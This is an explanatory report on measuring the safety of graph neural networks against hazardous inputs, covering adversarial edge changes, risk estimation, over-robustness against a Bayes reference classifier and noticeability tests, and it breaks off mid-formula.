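# Measuring the safety of graph neural networks against hazardous inputs

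## Graph neural networks, hazards and what a safety measurement estimates

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that makes predictions from a graph, which is a set of items (nodes) and the links between them (edges). In a bank's payment data, the nodes are accounts and the edges are payments. In a molecule they are atoms and bonds, and in a power grid they are substations and transmission lines. Each node usually also has features, which are numbers that describe that item alone, such as the age of an account or the charge of an atom. An ordinary classifier uses only these features, one item at a time, while a GNN also uses the links. Bahi (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, surveys twelve areas of use, from drug discovery to fraud detection, and describes GNNs as the default choice for data with this structure.

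In some of those areas a wrong prediction can hurt people. *Safety in Graph Machine Learning* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples of a fraud detector that flags legitimate transactions after the data have shifted, a toxicity model that misjudges a new drug, and an epidemic forecast that sends medical resources to the wrong region. Any of these models may have scored well on held-out test data and still fail on an input unlike those data, whether the input differs by accident or because somebody altered it. Measuring safety means estimating how often such inputs arrive, how often the model then fails, and how much harm those failures cause.

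### How one added edge changes a prediction

Most GNNs work by message passing. Each node starts with its features. In every round, or layer, the network gathers the current representations of a node's neighbours, combines them into one summary that does not depend on the neighbours' order, and merges that summary with the node's own representation. For a node v with representation h_v:

m_v = Aggregate({h_u : u is a neighbour of v})

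new h_v = Update(m_v, h_v)

After k rounds, a node's representation depends on everything within k steps of it. The same learned functions serve every node, so one trained model can run on graphs of any size.

In a toy example, four bank accounts, A, B, C and D, each have a single feature, a suspicion score between 0 and 1 based on the account's own records. Payments link A to B, B to C, and C to D. A model runs one round of message passing, which replaces each account's score with the plain average of its own score and its neighbours' scores. It labels an account fraudulent if the new score exceeds 0.5. A and B are fraudulent, C and D are honest, and the model labels all four correctly. A's owner then sends one small payment to D, which adds a link between A and D.

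| Account | Own score | After message passing | After message passing, with edge A–D added |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| D | 0.0 | 0.10 | 0.33 |

A drops below the threshold and passes as honest, although its own suspicion score is still 0.8.

Trained networks use learned weights in place of the plain average. In the graph convolutional network (GCN), a common design, the update is

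new h_v = σ( Σ_u h_u W / √(d_u d_v) ),

where the sum runs over v and its neighbours, d is a node's number of edges plus one, W is a matrix that training adjusts, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. With this weighting, and W and σ left out, A's score goes from 0.64 to 0.47, so the flip does not hinge on the averaging rule. It does depend on A's degree, the number of edges it has. A had one edge, and the new neighbour therefore took up a third of its average. An account with 20 edges would give a new neighbour a weight of one in 22.

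*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018), the first study of deliberate attacks on graphs with node features, raised two possibilities about how links affect a model's robustness. Predictions that rest on several nodes might withstand an error in any one of them, or a change at one node could spread to many others. Both happen in the toy graph. If a clerk misrecords A's own score as 0.45, B's score still pulls the average up to 0.525 and A keeps the right label. With a second round of message passing, however, A's result also depends on B's other neighbours. A then ends at 0.62 on the original graph, but at 0.55 if the only change is a new link from B to D, even though A's own features and edges stay the same. The paper calls this kind of indirect manipulation an influencer attack, and gives the example of a fraudster who hijacks a few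 accounts to change the prediction for another account he doesn't control. In the paper's experiments, a few alterations were enough to lower accuracy sharply.

The toy model works because linked accounts tend to belong to the same class, a property known as homophily. Two of the three original edges join accounts of the same class, and adding the edge A–D makes that two of four. In a heterophilous graph, where linked nodes mostly differ in class, averaging over neighbours can make the classes harder to tell apart. Bahi finds that heterophily weakens the same models in almost every area of use.

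The classification margin is a standard measure of how close a prediction is to flipping. It is the log-probability of the correct class minus that of its strongest rival, so a negative value means a wrong prediction. If A's score is read as a probability of fraud, its margin is ln(0.70/0.30) = 0.85 before the new edge and ln(0.467/0.533) = −0.13 after it. The attack of Zügner and colleagues searches for the alteration that lowers this margin the most. *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks* (2025) uses the same term for the change in the correct class's probability, which for A would be −0.23, so margins from different papers may not be comparable.

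Labelling accounts is an example of node classification, the task that most safety tests use. In link prediction, the model predicts whether an edge exists or will appear between two nodes, for instance whether a customer will buy a product. In graph classification, the model gives one answer for a whole graph, such as whether a molecule is toxic. It usually does this by averaging the final representations of all the graph's nodes. Depending on the task, one failure is a mislabelled account, a wrong link or a misclassified molecule.

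### What a test allows, and when

A test that deliberately alters a graph needs a limit on the changes, or the tester could replace the graph with a different one. The usual limit is a budget, the largest number of edges or feature entries that may change. The budget and any other rules define the perturbation set, which contains every altered graph that the test allows. This set grows very quickly with the budget. Cora-ML, a citation network used in many such tests, has 2,810 papers and 7,981 links in the version of Zügner and colleagues. It has about 3.9 million pairs of papers, so there are about 3.9 million ways to add or remove one link and around 8 × 10³⁰ ways to change five.

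A budget that sounds small can still be generous. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, point out that 5% of the edges of Cora-ML comes to 798 changes, while the average paper there has 5.68 links. An attacker could spend such a budget on rewriting many neighbourhoods completely, so they add a second cap on the changes around each node. (The figure of 798 fits a count in which every link appears twice, once in each direction, since 5% of 7,981 is only 399. Anyone who compares budgets between papers should check for this.)

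The timing of an alteration matters as much as its size. In an evasion attack, the graph is altered after training, so the model's parameters don't change. In a poisoning attack, it is altered before training, so the model learns from the altered graph. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020) and most later work use this division. Which attack is realistic depends on how the data arrive. In the transductive setting, the graph is fixed, all its nodes are present during training, and the task is to predict the labels that are missing. In the inductive setting, new nodes join after training. Zügner and colleagues argued that poisoning is the natural threat to a fixed graph, because whoever predicts its missing labels trains the model on the graph as it is, including any alterations.

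Many papers have run evasion tests on fixed graphs, but Gosch and colleagues show that such a test has a trivial solution. A model can store the clean training graph, discard whatever graph it receives at test time, and answer from the stored copy. Its error is then the same with or without an attack, for any attack and any budget, so it is perfectly robust in the formal sense. It would be useless to a bank, because most changes in a payment graph are real. Gosch and colleagues also found this problem in practice when they trained a flexible GNN on attacked versions of the Cora citation network, with labels that an earlier model had guessed from the clean graph. The GNN's accuracy stayed almost constant under severe alteration because it had in effect memorised which features went with which guessed label. *EvA* (2025), which searches for damaging alterations with an evolutionary algorithm,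 calls robustness on a fixed graph a false impression for the same reason, and includes results for that setting only for completeness.

### Hazard, failure, harm and risk

Risk analysis in older industries offers useful vocabulary for relating the added edge A–D to safety. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) describes a hazard as a factor with the potential to cause harm. Risk is then the prevalence of the hazard, times people's exposure to it, times its damaging effect. In the paper's example of a wet floor, a fan that dries the floor sooner makes the hazard rarer, a warning sign reduces exposure, and a young adult who slips is less vulnerable than an elderly person. A bank can act on the same factors by making payments to strangers harder to send, screening out odd-looking accounts before the model scores them, or training a model that is less affected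 by a single new neighbour.

For a GNN, a hazard is a condition of the input, or of its source, that can lead to a harmful prediction. Examples are a data feed that drops some payments and a criminal who can create payments at will. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, reserve the word "threat" for a hazard with intent behind it, which would include the criminal but not the feed. A failure is the wrong prediction that results, in this case that account A is honest. Harm is the damage that follows in the world, here the stolen money. A failure may cause little harm if an analyst reviews A anyway, or if the bank can reverse the payment the next day. Hendrycks and Mazeika account for this by dividing risk by the ability to cope.

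They present their risk equation as notional, with a multiplication sign that only indicates interaction, and suggest weighting hazards by their probabilities to get an expected risk. A version with quantities that one could in principle measure is

risk = Σ_h P(h) × P(failure | h) × cost(h),

where the sum runs over hazards h, P(h) is the share of inputs that the hazard affects, P(failure | h) is the model's failure rate on those inputs, and cost(h) is the average harm of such a failure. The formula assumes that at most one hazard affects each input. When two often strike together, their combination needs a term of its own. Ordinary inputs need one too, because a model also fails on some of those.

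Wang and colleagues instead distinguish three aspects of safety in graph machine learning and sort the dangers to each by origin.

| Aspect | From the model | From the data | From an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability: steady performance despite poor-quality training data | Uncertain or overconfident predictions | Anomalous nodes, edges or graphs | Poisoning |
| Generalizability: steady performance when the data distribution changes | Poor adaptation to new data | Distribution shift | Evasion |
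| Confidentiality: protection of private data and of the model | Leaks through predictions or message passing | Private graphs spread over several owners | Theft of the model |

This organizes the literature well, but it separates some things that a safety measurement has to keep together. The false payment from A to D is a reliability problem if it enters the graph before training and a generalizability problem if it enters afterwards, although the criminal, the payment and the loss are the same. It also lists overconfidence as a "threat" alongside poisoning. In the hazard vocabulary, overconfidence is a vulnerability, which makes P(failure | h) high but has no effect until a hazard occurs. The table omits frequency and cost, so it shows a bank what might go wrong but doesn't help the bank choose between two models.

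This report covers hazardous inputs and leaves out privacy, which requires different tests. A model can label every account correctly and still leak who paid whom, so privacy has to be measured separately, with tests such as trying to reconstruct private links from the model's answers. Definitions of safety also vary. *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that leaves out privacy but includes class imbalance, fairness and interpretation alongside corrupted inputs and changed data.

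### Three quantities a test can estimate

Papers report at least three different quantities under the single name "robustness", and the toy graph is small enough to work them all out. The calculations here cover only the one-round model's result for account A, with one edge added or removed. Four accounts make six pairs, so there are six possible changes, and only adding the edge A–D makes the model fail on A.

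- Average failure under random change. If the tester picks one of the six changes at random, the model fails one time in six, or 17%.
- Worst-case failure within the perturbation set. One allowed change causes a failure, so the worst case is a failure rate of 100%.
- Failure probability in use. This depends on what happens to accounts like A in the world. If three in a hundred of their owners send a payment to someone like D and nothing else ever changes, it is 3%. If half of them do, it is 50%.

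The first quantity depends on the tester's random scheme as much as on the model. Removing edges at random, for example, would never have produced A–D. On a graph the size of Cora-ML, a tester who draws at random from millions of possible changes will rarely find the damaging ones, so a low average is weak evidence of what a determined attacker could do.

Gosch and colleagues measure the worst case as the largest number of test nodes that the model gets wrong on any one graph in the perturbation set. The attacker therefore chooses one altered graph for all the nodes. Some tests instead let the attacker choose a new graph for each target node. With the same perturbation set, this gives an equal or higher failure rate, so it matters which method a paper used.

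Worst-case failure is an upper limit on average failure and failure in use, provided that random and real-world perturbations both stay inside the perturbation set. Average failure can be higher or lower than failure in use, as the 3% and the 50% show. Only failure in use enters the risk formula directly, but nobody can compute it from a benchmark alone, because that requires knowing how often each hazard occurs.

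### Two fraud detectors that change places

Suppose a bank must choose between two fraud detectors, P and Q, which do equally well on ordinary accounts. The figures here are invented. The first hazard is missing payment records, which affect 5% of accounts. When a detector fails on one of these accounts, the bank freezes an honest customer's account, at an average cost of $200. P fails on 2% of them and Q on 10%. The second hazard is camouflage, where a fraudster pays a few honest accounts in order to look like them, as A did. Each failure lets through a fraud worth $1,000, and P fails 40% of the time and Q 15%.

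The cost of this depends on how common camouflage is. The table gives the expected number of failures from the two hazards, and the cost of those failures, per 100,000 accounts.

| Share of accounts with camouflage | P: failures | P: cost | Q: failures | Q: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 140 | $60,000 | 515 | $115,000 |
| 1% | 500 | $420,000 | 650 | $250,000 |

P is much safer than Q when camouflage is rare, but Q is safer when camouflage is ten times as common. The two are equally safe when 320 in 100,000 accounts (0.32%) are camouflaged. The models and their test results are the same in both rows.

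In the second row, P still has the lower failure probability, 0.50% against 0.65%, but it costs the bank $170,000 more. A count of failures gives a frozen account and a missed fraud the same weight. So even a perfect estimate of failure in use can lead to the wrong ranking of two models if they fail in different ways.

The ranking of real models also changes with the hazard, though these results don't include costs. Guo and colleagues added strong random noise to node features and, separately, deleted half of the edges. LLaGA, which connects graphs to a language model, was more stable under feature noise but lost accuracy when edges were deleted. UniGraph2, which was built to transfer between different kinds of graph, showed the opposite pattern. Guo and colleagues conclude that the choice of model should depend on the failure expected in deployment. That seems right, and it requires an estimate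 of how often each hazard occurs, which has to come from people who know the application rather than from a benchmark.

### From "robust" to "safe"

Suppose the bank's engineers attack both models by adding a handful of edges around known fraudulent accounts. Q still catches 85% of these accounts, and P catches 60%. The engineers report that Q is robust and therefore safe. Inferring safety from robustness requires several further premises, any of which could be false even if the test result is correct.

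A worst-case claim requires the attack to have found the worst case in the perturbation set. An attack is a search, so if it stops at a 15% failure rate, the worst case is at least 15%, and a better search might find 30%. Only a proof that covers every allowed change can set an upper limit. The bank might argue that 15% is already pessimistic because real fraudsters know less about the model than its own engineers do. That may be right, but the safety claim then rests on an untested assumption about fraudsters.

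The perturbation set must also cover the hazards that matter. With camouflage at 0.1%, missing records account for $100,000 of Q's $115,000 cost. This set contained only added edges, so the test covered only the source of the other 13%. P failed the test more often but would have been the better choice, so a less robust model can be safer. A set can also understate what attackers can do, since a fraudster may make more than five payments. Hendrycks and colleagues criticise research on adversarial robustness for concentrating on small changes to an input, and note that malicious software need not closely resemble any harmless program as long as it gets past the detector.

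The test also has to resemble use. If the engineers trained and tested Q on one frozen copy of the payment graph, part of its 85% may come from memorizing that graph, in which case the figure overstates the protection new accounts will get. If the bank retrains Q every month on current payments, the training data will already contain some camouflage, which is a form of poisoning. A test that altered the graph only after training has not measured the effect of poisoning.

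Hazard frequencies would also have to stay constant, and they tend not to when there is an intelligent opponent. Camouflage may become more common because a model handles it badly, whereas a broken data feed does not. If the bank picks P because camouflage is rare, fraudsters who discover that it works four times in ten have good reason to use it more, and P loses its advantage once 0.32% of accounts are involved. For deliberate hazards, P(h) therefore depends partly on P(failure | h), even though the two appear as separate factors in the formula. This is the best argument for giving worst-case results some weight even where attacks are rare today.

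Even if all of this is in order, the test only compares Q with P. At the higher rate of camouflage, Q misses 150 frauds per 100,000 accounts, and whether a bank can tolerate that depends on its finances and customers. In a power grid or a hospital, the tolerable rate may be orders of magnitude lower, and showing that failures are that rare requires far more test cases than most benchmarks contain.

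Nearly every test also assumes that the correct label stays the same when the input is changed. The engineers relied on this when they added edges and counted every changed prediction as a failure. The assumption held in their test because they had invented the payments, but outside the test an added edge is also evidence. If A's link to D is a decoy, A is as fraudulent as before and the drop from 0.70 to 0.47 is an error. But if the link records rent that A has paid to an honest landlord for three years, the lower score may be the better one, and a model that still gave 0.70 would pass the test but be wrong about A.

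## When an altered graph still supports the same answer

A robustness test is fair only if the altered graph still supports the original answer, as it does with the decoy payment but not with the rent. This is hard to check on graphs.

When an image is altered, people can check whether it still supports the same answer. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) made small changes to pictures of handwritten digits and asked several people what each picture now showed. Changing 20 pixels was enough to turn a 3 into a 5. One model was proven to keep its correct prediction on 87% of test images under any change up to a certain size. On pictures changed within that limit, the model agreed with people only 60% of the time when a program had made the changes, and 12% of the time when a person had. The proof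 was valid, but it guaranteed the old answer even for pictures that now showed a different digit.

Nobody can look at a payment graph with a million accounts and see whether an alteration has changed an account's correct label. Most tests instead allow only a small number of changes and assume that so few can't affect the correct label.

### Why a small budget is not enough

Most nodes in the Cora-ML citation network have fewer than three edges, so a few changes can replace all the evidence that the graph holds about a node. In their work on adversarial training, Gosch and colleagues attacked a GCN on this network with moderate budgets for the whole graph. Most of the nodes whose predictions flipped had received more changes than they had edges.

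Summary statistics of the graph don't solve this either. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm and colleagues, 2023) describes a swap that replaces the edges i–j and u–v with i–v and u–j. Every node keeps its degree, so a statistical test of degrees can't detect the change. But if i and j belong to one class and u and v to the other, each swap turns two same-class edges into two mixed ones, and enough swaps make a homophilous graph heterophilous.

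An ideal measure of distance would place every input closer to all inputs with the same answer than to any input with a different one. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task itself, because anyone who had it could classify a new input perfectly by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour.

### A reference classifier for the right answer

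Gosch, Sturm and colleagues therefore include the right answer in the definition. They pair the model under test, f, with a reference classifier, g, whose output represents the answer that a given graph supports. f can then fail on an altered graph from the perturbation set in two ways.

| | Adversarial example | Over-robust example |
|---|---|---|
| On the original graph | f agrees with g | f agrees with g |
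| g on the altered graph | Keeps its answer | Changes its answer |
| f on the altered graph | Changes its answer | Keeps its answer |

Suppose g is an investigator who knows the full history of every payment, and both she and the bank's model classify account A as fraudulent. Then a new link appears between A and D. If she recognises the link as a decoy but the model now labels A honest, the new graph is an adversarial example. If she sees that the link reflects three years of rent payments and decides that A is honest, but the model still labels it fraudulent, the graph is an over-robust example, which a conventional test would count as a success.

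*Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (Suggala, Prasad and colleagues, 2018) introduced the idea of judging perturbations against a reference classifier, for data such as images, where each item is separate from the others. The over-robust case corresponds to Tramèr's altered digits.

### Graphs whose best classifier is known

An investigator with full knowledge doesn't exist, but one can generate artificial graphs by a known recipe and work out the best possible answer from the recipe. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues use the contextual stochastic block model (CSBM), which builds a graph one node at a time:

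1. A coin flip gives the node one of two classes.
2. The node draws its features from a bell curve centred on the average for its class. The distance between the two class averages is K standard deviations.
3. The node links to each existing node with probability p if they share a class and with probability q if they don't.

With p set to about 0.63% and q to about 0.15%, a node in a graph of 1,000 nodes has on average 3.2 neighbours of its own class and 0.7 of the other, which closely matches the citation network Cora. K controls how much the features reveal about a node's class. At K = 0.1 they are almost useless, and at K = 5 they alone identify the class 99.3% of the time.

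Because we know how the graphs are generated, we can use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each class for a newly added node, given its features, its edges and the labels of all the other nodes. The Bayes classifier, g, picks the more probable class, and no classifier with the same information can make fewer errors on average. It is still wrong 9.7% of the time at K = 0.5, so the best-supported answer may differ from a particular node's true class.

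The calculation is simple enough to follow by hand. The log-odds for a class are the sum of a term for the features and a term for each possible edge. Adding a link to a node of the other class lowers the log-odds of the node's own class by

ln(p/q) + ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≈ 1.46,

so each such link divides the odds by about 4.3. Removing a link to a node of the same class has exactly the same effect. These are the two fastest ways to change g's answer.

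Suppose a graph has two classes of equal size, K is 1, and a node has three neighbours of its own class and one of the other. If the node's features are average for its class, they add 0.5 to the log-odds. The table shows what happens as the node gains links to the other class.

| Links added | Log-odds of original class | Probability of original class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4 | 97% |
| 1 | 2.0 | 88% |
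| 2 | 0.5 | 62% |
| 3 | −1.0 | 28% |

g changes its answer after the third link. A model that changes its answer after one or two links is too sensitive, and one that keeps it after three is over-robust. This node has a degree of 4, so a test with a budget equal to the degree would require a model to withstand four changes, two more than g can.

### How often an allowed change alters the meaning

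For each value of K, Gosch, Sturm and colleagues generated ten graphs and added a new node to each 1,000 times. Each time, they used the whole budget to link the new node to nodes of the other class, and checked whether g's answer changed. The table gives the percentage of test nodes for which it changed.

| Budget (edges) | K = 0.5 | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.2 | 9.1 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
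| 2 | 31.2 | 25.7 | 14.1 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 53.8 | 46.8 | 28.8 | 14.3 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 73.0 | 66.6 | 47.0 | 25.7 | 3.4 |
| Node's degree | 60.0 | 55.4 | 39.6 | 21.9 | 3.2 |
| Degree + 2 | 100 | 99.4 | 80.5 | 51.7 | 9.1 |

At K = 1, where features alone give the right answer 68% of the time, changing up to three edges can change the right answer for almost half of the nodes. A model that kept its prediction on all of these altered graphs would count as perfectly robust in a conventional test, but it would be wrong on 47% of them. The number of edge changes g can withstand grows in proportion to a node's degree, but on average it rarely exceeds the degree as long as the edges matter (K up to 3).

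These figures give the share of nodes whose perturbation set contains at least one meaning-changing graph. The share of all allowed graphs that change the meaning would be lower, because random edges often connect a node to others of its own class. But attackers don't add random edges. When Nettack, the attack of Zügner and colleagues, chose the changes with a budget equal to the node's degree, g's answer changed for 50.0% of nodes at K = 1, compared with 55.4% in the table.

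### Measuring over-robustness

To put a number on the problem, Gosch, Sturm and colleagues count how many changes a prediction withstands, divide by the node's degree, and average over all test nodes. R(f) is this average when every change within the budget counts. R(f,g) stops counting once g changes its answer. The over-robust share of the measured robustness is

R_over = 1 − R(f,g) / R(f).

In an example with two nodes, each node's budget equals its degree. The first is the node of degree 4 from above, where f keeps its prediction through all four changes. The conventional score is 4/4, but g's prediction flips at the third change, so only two changes count and the corrected score is 2/4. The second node has two neighbours, both of its own class. Here f's prediction flips at the second change, while g's would not flip until the third, so both scores are 1/2. Averaging over the two nodes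 gives R(f) = 0.75 and R(f,g) = 0.5, so R_over is 33%. The model is over-robust at the first node and has an adversarial example at the second, so a single robustness score can hide errors in both directions.

The paper tests six GNN designs and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary neural network that uses only a node's features. The weak attack in the next table links the target to nodes of the other class whose features are most similar to its own. All figures are percentages for K = 0.5 and a budget equal to the degree. "+LP" means the model also uses label propagation, explained below.

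| Model | R_over, weak attack | +LP | R_over, Nettack | +LP | Accuracy | +LP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 30.3 | 20.9 | 11.4 | 3.6 | 71.5 | 86.1 |
| SGC | 29.6 | 18.2 | 4.6 | 1.1 | 73.5 | 87.0 |
| APPNP | 30.1 | 22.0 | 10.1 | 5.6 | 76.7 | 86.3 |
| GAT | 29.2 | 20.5 | 15.1 | 6.8 | 77.6 | 86.7 |
| GATv2 | 29.4 | 20.8 | 12.4 | 6.3 | 76.7 | 86.4 |
| GraphSAGE | 32.3 | 21.2 | 17.7 | 7.4 | 70.6 | 86.4 |
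| MLP | 35.6 | 14.8 | 26.4 | 6.9 | 57.2 | 88.8 |

The MLP ignores edges, so changing them can't change its predictions. Its over-robustness of 35.6% is therefore the most this weak attack could detect in any model, and every GNN comes close to it. Over-robustness shrinks as the features become more informative, because most of the allowed changes then leave the correct answer the same. For the GCN, it falls to 14.1% at K = 2 and 0.4% at K = 5.

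R_over depends on the attack as well as the model. A strong attack flips f's prediction early, often before the meaning has changed, and so leaves little surplus robustness to measure. For the GCN, R_over was only 7.6% under an attack that uses the model's own gradients. Under strong attacks, correcting for meaning barely changed the conventional ranking of models. Under a weak attack that adds random neighbours of the other class, label propagation alone ranked as clearly the least robust method, because changing its answer counted against it even when the right answer had changed. After the correction, it was the most robust for K up to 0.5.

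### What label propagation adds

Label propagation spreads the known labels along the edges. In each round, a node's label becomes a blend of its neighbours' current labels and its own starting label. When label propagation runs on top of a GNN, the GNN's predicted probabilities serve as the starting labels of nodes whose class is unknown. In the table, this combination cuts over-robustness for every model and raises accuracy, by almost 15 points for the GCN. It also often increased robustness to truly adversarial changes, as long as the edges mattered.

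Part of the reason is probably that g, the Bayes classifier, sees the true label of every neighbour, while the GNNs see only features and edges when they make a prediction. At K = 0.5, a neighbour's features are a poor guide to its class, and the weak attack makes this worse by choosing neighbours that look like the target. A GNN that ignores such a neighbour may be using its evidence sensibly, even though it gives the wrong answer. Label propagation supplies the missing labels, and alone it reaches 89.2% accuracy at K = 0.5, only a point below the Bayes classifier. Gosch and colleagues similarly conclude that leaving known labels out of the prediction can seriously limit GNNs.

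When most labels are unknown, as in many applications, a fairer g would also have to infer them. Duranthon and Zdeborová (2023), in *Optimal Inference in Contextual Stochastic Block Models*, derive an algorithm for this case and conjecture that it is optimal. They find that existing GNNs can perform considerably worse. *Statistical physics analysis of graph neural networks* (2025) also uses the CSBM to study how closely GNNs approach the optimum. An optimal algorithm of this kind could serve as g when few labels are known, although neither paper is about attacks.

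### Robustness without a loss of accuracy

A classifier that gives every node the same answer has no adversarial examples, because its prediction never changes and so the last condition in the definition can't hold. It would get a perfect conventional robustness score. But it has over-robust examples wherever it was right at first and g's answer then changes, so the second measure can distinguish it from a useful model.

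A more common worry is that robustness reduces accuracy, which can happen when the budget and labels are fixed. A conventional test with a budget of three would require a model to keep its prediction for the node in the worked example after three added links. But 72% of the nodes that naturally have the resulting neighbourhood belong to the other class, so a model that meets the requirement misclassifies most of those nodes.

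If g determines which predictions should stay the same, the conflict disappears. Gosch and colleagues consider a model that minimizes its ordinary error rate plus a penalty for adversarial and over-robust examples, with any weights on the two. They prove that this model is always a Bayes classifier for a newly added node if g is one too and the set of models to choose from contains one. The Bayes classifier has the lowest possible error rate, and its penalty is zero because it agrees with g on every graph. Any model that disagrees with it on more than a negligible set of graphs makes more errors, and its penalty can't be lower than zero.

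Suggala and colleagues had proved a similar result for independent data, and the extension to graphs is useful because a new node's label depends on existing nodes. The theorem doesn't show that training will find such a model or that common GNNs can represent it.

Accuracy still has to be measured separately. A classifier that always predicts the opposite class from g never matches g on an original graph, so the first condition is never met and the classifier has neither adversarial nor over-robust examples. But at K = 0.5 it would be wrong 90.3% of the time.

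### Real graphs, where g is unknown

An obvious objection is that real payment networks and citation networks come with no recipe, and so with no g. The CSBM is also highly simplified, with two classes and none of the few very highly connected nodes that many real networks have. Over-robustness was about as high in repeat experiments on a second artificial model that does produce such nodes. Restricting Nettack to changes that preserve the degree distribution made almost no difference.

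On real data, they could only look for similar behaviour. They took correctly classified nodes in five citation networks, linked each one to similar-looking nodes of a single other class, and counted the edges needed to flip the prediction. With a GCN on Cora-ML, the prediction for the median node of degree 1 stayed the same after more than ten added edges. When only 20 nodes per class were labelled for training, predictions for nodes of degree 1 survived over 40 added edges on average in all four networks tested, though this figure uses whichever class took the most edges to cause a flip. Adding label propagation lowered these numbers but barely changed accuracy, which was 86.7% on Cora-ML with full labels, compared with 87.1% without label propagation.

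This is consistent with over-robustness but doesn't prove it. A paper with one citation might still deserve its old label after ten misleading links if its text makes the topic clear, just as the correct answer for nodes at K = 5 usually stays the same. A model that changes its prediction after fewer edits, at equal accuracy, could be less over-robust or more fragile, and we can't tell which without g. The study presents over-robustness as a conjecture for the most robust predictions on Cora-ML. This is plausible, because it is hard to see why 40 contrary links should carry so little weight for a model that is supposed to learn from links.

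Later work has tried several substitutes for g. One is the adversarial-training paper's limit on changes around each node, which Gosch and colleagues set at half the node's degree, rounded down. Under attack with a budget of 25% on Cora-ML, a standard GCN was 48.5% accurate with this limit and 38.0% without it. They also trained a flexible GNN on a small social network against attacks with no limit per node, and it learned to ignore the edges almost entirely. The limit helps preserve the right answer but doesn't guarantee it. A node of degree 4 can have two changes, and in the CSBM at K = 1, two changes were enough to alter the right answer for a quarter of all nodes. A node of degree 1 has a budget of zero, so the attacker can't change its edges.

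Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AHSG*, use the Bayes classifier to grade attacks. On CSBM graphs with K = 0.5, it classified 92.4% of nodes correctly before any attack. The table shows its accuracy after three of the attacks they compared.

| Attack | GCN accuracy | Nodes that g still classifies correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 92.4% |
| EpoAtk | 59.7% | 77.4% |
| PGD | 60.7% | 83.2% |
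| AHSG | 58.6% | 90.3% |

EpoAtk lowered the GCN's accuracy by 12.7 points and that of g, the Bayes classifier, by 15.0, so much of the apparent damage may come from nodes whose right answer changed. AHSG, the paper's own attack, lowered the GCN's accuracy by 13.8 points but g's by only 2.1. Most of its successes must therefore be real adversarial examples, and a GCN can fail badly on graphs that still support the original answers. On Cora and other real networks, Yuan and colleagues had no Bayes classifier to check against. There the attack tries to preserve meaning as a GNN's hidden layer represents it, which is circular if GNNs represent meaning incorrectly.

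Another approach is to choose tasks where the right answer can be computed. *Expressivity of Graph Neural Networks Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) tests GNNs on counting small patterns in a graph, such as triangles. A program can recount the patterns after any edit, so the right answer is always known exactly. This doesn't work for fraud detection, where no formula defines the answer. *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (2024) uses tasks closer to real applications. It tests attention-based relatives of GNNs, including on graphs of how fake news spreads, and tries to measure how well the attacks preserve meaning. Some models failed catastrophically even when the changes were limited to ones that make sense for the task.

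Even so, budgets remain a common argument. *Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?* (2026) argues that its attack is stealthy because changing few edges and words can shift the homophily of the whole graph only by a bounded amount. That bound barely limits the change around any one node. In Cora-ML, replacing all three links of a paper removes only 0.04% of the network's links, but it removes all the information those links gave about the paper.

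Even a g that is perfect for honestly created graphs could mislead a bank, because it also treats forged links as evidence. If a fraudster adds three decoy payments to honest accounts, g may change its answer though the account is still fraudulent, and the "over-robust" model that still flags it is right. If criminals instead take over an honest account and its payments change, the old answer is wrong. The two cases can look identical in the graph. In the worked example, the original class has a probability of 28% after three added links if all links are honest. But if more than about 31% of the nodes with this pattern got it through forgery, keeping the old answer is the better choice. What counts as over-robust in use therefore depends on how common forgery is, which can't be determined from the graph alone.

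## Whether an alteration would be noticed

A forged payment does little harm if the bank recognises and deletes it before the model scores the account. An alteration's noticeability is how easily a defender could tell that someone made it. This is separate from whether the altered graph still supports the same answer. Suppose A's owner sends one cent to each of 300 strangers in a single night. A is as fraudulent as before, so the right answer is the same, but any analyst who opens the account will see that something is wrong. If a criminal instead takes over an honest account and makes three ordinary-looking payments, the right answer changes, but nobody has a reason to investigate.

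Whether analysts would notice an alteration can affect which model is safer. Of the two fraud detectors P and Q, Q was cheaper when more than 0.32% of accounts used camouflage. If 1% of accounts use it but analysts catch 70% of those before either model scores them, only 0.3% get through and P is cheaper. A benchmark full of alterations that any analyst would catch can therefore favour the wrong model. Many papers try to prevent this by allowing only alterations that pass a test meant to screen out noticeable ones, so the benchmark depends on how good that test is.

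### Comparing a graph before and after

Nobody can judge by eye whether an alteration to a large graph is noticeable. Zügner and colleagues point out that the smallest possible change to a graph is a whole edge, whereas a pixel can change by an arbitrarily small amount. Researchers instead compute a number for every node in the original graph and in the altered one, then run a statistical test on the two sets. If the test doesn't reject its null hypothesis, they count the alteration as unnoticeable.

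| Test | Number computed for each node | Null hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio, degrees | Number of edges | Both sets of degrees follow the same power law |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS), degrees | Number of edges | Both sets come from the same distribution |
| KS, clustering coefficients | Share of pairs of neighbours that link to each other | Both sets come from the same distribution |
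| KS, node homophily | Similarity between the node's features and those of its neighbours | Both sets come from the same distribution |

Zügner and colleagues introduced the likelihood-ratio test for this purpose. It assumes a power law, in which the share of nodes with degree d is proportional to d^(−α). The tester estimates α from the original graph, from the altered graph and from both together, and computes

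Λ = 2 × [ℓ(original) + ℓ(altered) − ℓ(both together)],

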